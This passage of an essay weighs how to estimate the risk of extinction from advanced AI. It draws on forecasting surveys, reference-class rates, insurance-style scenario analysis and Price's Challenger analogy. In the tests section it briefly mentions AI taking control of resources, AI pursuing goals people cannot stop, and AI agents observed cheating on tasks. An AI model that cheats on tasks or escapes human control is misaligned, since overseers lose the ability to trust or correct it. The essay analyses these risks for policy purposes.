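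They also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster may give a higher number to be safe. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Yet both groups in the same tournament underestimated the progress of AI, which is one such reason.

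### Why people state numbers anyway

Forecasters reply that everyone already makes estimates, usually in words. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, and people understand such words very differently. Numbers also let readers track how opinion changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while commentators still disagreed.

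Stating beliefs as numbers can also expose a contradiction that would go unnoticed in words like "very unlikely" and "I'd be more worried". Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted attack on the power grid at 1%, but says such an attack would raise the extinction risk to one in 1,000. Those beliefs cannot all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-1,000 risk already makes the extinction risk at least ten in a million.

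This is a good defence of stating numbers, but it doesn't make the numbers accurate. The Metaculus crowd could watch troops gathering at a border. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for much the same reason, as they can soon be checked.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also limits what they can conclude. They say that governments should not restrict AI development, because restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader correctly replied under the essay that someone who can't estimate a risk can't be confident that a policy would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that work under a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader would add that policies should also help if the risk is high.

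Another commenter pointed out that a single probability of doom is unclear without a stated assumption about what people will do to prevent it. For an asteroid, the baseline is clear, because it will hit unless someone diverts it. AI has no such baseline, since companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which can't be learned from a survey of overall probabilities.

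### Numbers from reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tries to produce better numbers by collecting dozens of rates from groups of events that superhuman AI might resemble. The table gives the results for extinction over 50 years.

| Reference class | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species appeared | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
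| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other suggested causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Depending on how one combines these classes, the chance of extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 is between one in 10,000 and one in six. Freitas-Groff concludes that the danger is "not a case of Pascal's mugging", but that most of the classes do not support a probability of doom above 50%. The estimated chance that AI takes control of resources people now hold is higher, between 5% and 60%.

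The estimate depends heavily on which species are counted. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the rate is 50%. If the class includes all eight species of great ape, seven of which caused no such extinctions, the rate falls to 6%, and with all 450 or so primates it falls to 0.1%. Facts about animals can't settle which of these classes AI belongs to.

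The figure for inventions depends mostly on the starting belief, because no invention has ended humanity. After n inventions without one ending humanity, the rule used here puts the chance that the next one will at 0.5/(n + 1). That is about 6% if one counts seven broad categories of invention, and 0.6% if one counts 81 individual inventions. Laplace's rule would nearly double both figures.

The result also depends on the type of average. The ordinary mean of the classes is 3.75%, while the geometric mean, which gives very low values more influence, is 0.03%. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and offers it only as a starting point. It supports the modest conclusion that anyone who wants a probability as small as a mugger's needs a reason to reject nearly all these comparisons. But it can't support a particular figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that none of the classes involves anything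 like losing control of a superintelligent machine.

### Numbers from imagined scenarios

When there are no past cases, analysts can use hypothetical ones. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing exercise in which the US government describes a terrorist attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, with a light wind from the south-west. Nothing like this has happened, but insurers know which buildings and workers they cover in the affected area.

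Carpenter and colleagues want a permanent version of this for AI. An agency would write a detailed scenario, and underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate its yearly probability and its cost. The agency would add the result to a running total, publish it and write the next scenario. The expected yearly loss is the sum of each event's yearly frequency times its average cost, including both events that have happened and events that someone has imagined.

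Suppose AI causes recorded losses of $500 million a year. Underwriters give one imagined disaster a chance of one in 1,000 a year and a cost of $100 billion, and another a chance of one in 10,000 a year and a cost of $2 trillion. These add $100 million and $200 million to the expected annual loss, bringing it to $800 million. An analyst who used only the record would miss more than a third of that total.

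Different people write the scenarios and estimate their probabilities, which is meant to stop writers from inflating the risk estimate by making their stories more horrible. A sceptical underwriter can give such a story a probability close to zero. In the paper's model, this improves the estimate if underwriters cut the probability fast enough as the disaster gets bigger. The model assumes they can do this, but the terrorism exercise is weak evidence that they can, because insurers in it mainly estimate the cost of an attack, not its probability. Underwriters also have no more past cases than anyone else from which to estimate the yearly chance of an AI-designed epidemic.

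Detail can also mislead. A story with five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, has only a 3% chance of coming true, though the steps may make it more convincing. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic events or ones they already understand, that one disaster can set off others, and that a hostile AI system might choose a route nobody had described. Their paper provides a method but doesn't estimate the risk from AI. The scenarios may be its most useful product, because a step-by-step story shows where someone could intervene. In one about a nerve agent on the New York subway, for instance, a company could detect the attacker's first request to its AI model.

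### High stakes and the burden of proof

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, thinks people ask too much of those who give warnings. The worse a possible failure is, he argues, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He criticises a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called such talk fearmongering. To dismiss a risk of that size responsibly, the editors would have needed to be extremely sure they were right.

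Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests using the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk.

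Testing alone could not show that AI meets such a standard, because by the rule of three it would take 30 million independent trials without a failure. If people had to prove that much safety before building anything new, they would build very little. Price recognizes that his principle carries this risk, and admits that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

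That answer relies heavily on expertise. The Challenger engineers had designed the part that failed and had data on how cold affected it. AI researchers understand current systems, but not ones that nobody has built, and leading researchers disagree. Price correctly argues that high stakes make a warning worth investigating even when it is probably wrong, because an investigation is usually a small burden compared with the disaster. An expensive response needs stronger justification, because it can also do serious harm.

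### Four tests for a claim that the process has changed

These arguments suggest how to tell a supported warning from a Pascal's mugging. The person giving the warning should be able to name a condition that has changed or will change and explain how that would lead to harm. There should be signs observable before the disaster, or at least a test that could produce them. The probability should come from evidence about the cause, and nobody should adjust it or the stakes to get the answer they want. A bigger disaster may deserve a lower probability, but only because fewer things could cause it.

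| Test | The mugger | The Swiss franc in early January 2015 | Extinction from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that changes | None | The central bank stops buying euros at 1.20 francs | People are no longer the most capable agents |
| Path to harm | Magic | The euro drops to whatever traders will pay | AI pursues goals that conflict with people's, and they can't stop it |
| Signs beforehand | None | The bank's growing pile of euros | Faster progress, and AI agents that cheat |
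| Probability independent of the stakes | No, the mugger raises the offer until it pays | Yes, estimated from option prices | Depends on who gives it |

The warning about the franc passes all four tests, and a bank could have applied them before the franc jumped. The warning about phone masts passes one, because the campaigner can name a new radio frequency, but it fails the other three.

A warning can pass these tests and still be wrong, as American banks found in 2020, when unemployment jumped but government aid kept defaults low. A warning about a real danger can also come close to failing them. The fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5 had not shown up on Ariane 4, and only an engineering test would have revealed it. The tests help decide which warnings deserve a serious estimate, but a warning can pass them even when disaster is unlikely.

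For AI, the result depends on the harm. The claim that AI will make cyberattacks much more common passes easily, because cheaper attempts make more attacks profitable and reported attacks are already rising. The claim about extinction passes the first test, since even sceptics agree that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. People might still keep control by restricting and monitoring it, however. The weakest part of the extinction claim is the path to harm. Researchers have seen AI agents cheat on tasks, but the step from there to machines that people can't stop rests on argument. The signs so far fit that argument, but a useful and controllable technology would also improve quickly and sometimes misbehave.

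Advocates differ on the last test. The tournament's forecasters estimated how likely extinction was without being asked how bad it would be. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people count all the lives that might ever exist, which makes preventing extinction the top priority at almost any probability. The same reasoning would apply equally well to a claim that phone masts could cause extinction. A simple check is whether a proposal would still make sense if only people alive today counted.

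A decision-maker who can defend only a wide range of probabilities can calculate how high the risk must be for a measure to be worth its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of the world's output, and a $10 billion safety programme would cut its probability by a tenth. The programme pays for itself if the risk is above 0.1%. This threshold is below the median estimates of both the superforecasters and the AI experts, but above the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range. A programme with the same effect for $500 million would pay for itself above 0.005%, which is below the whole range, so it would be justified without settling which estimate is right. A halt to AI development that cost $5 trillion and halved the risk would pay for itself only above 10%. Putting a higher price on the catastrophe lowers all three thresholds, and with a high enough price any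 measure seems worthwhile, as in Pascal's wager. The claimed reduction in risk also needs evidence, because a programme that doesn't reduce the risk isn't worth funding however high the risk is.
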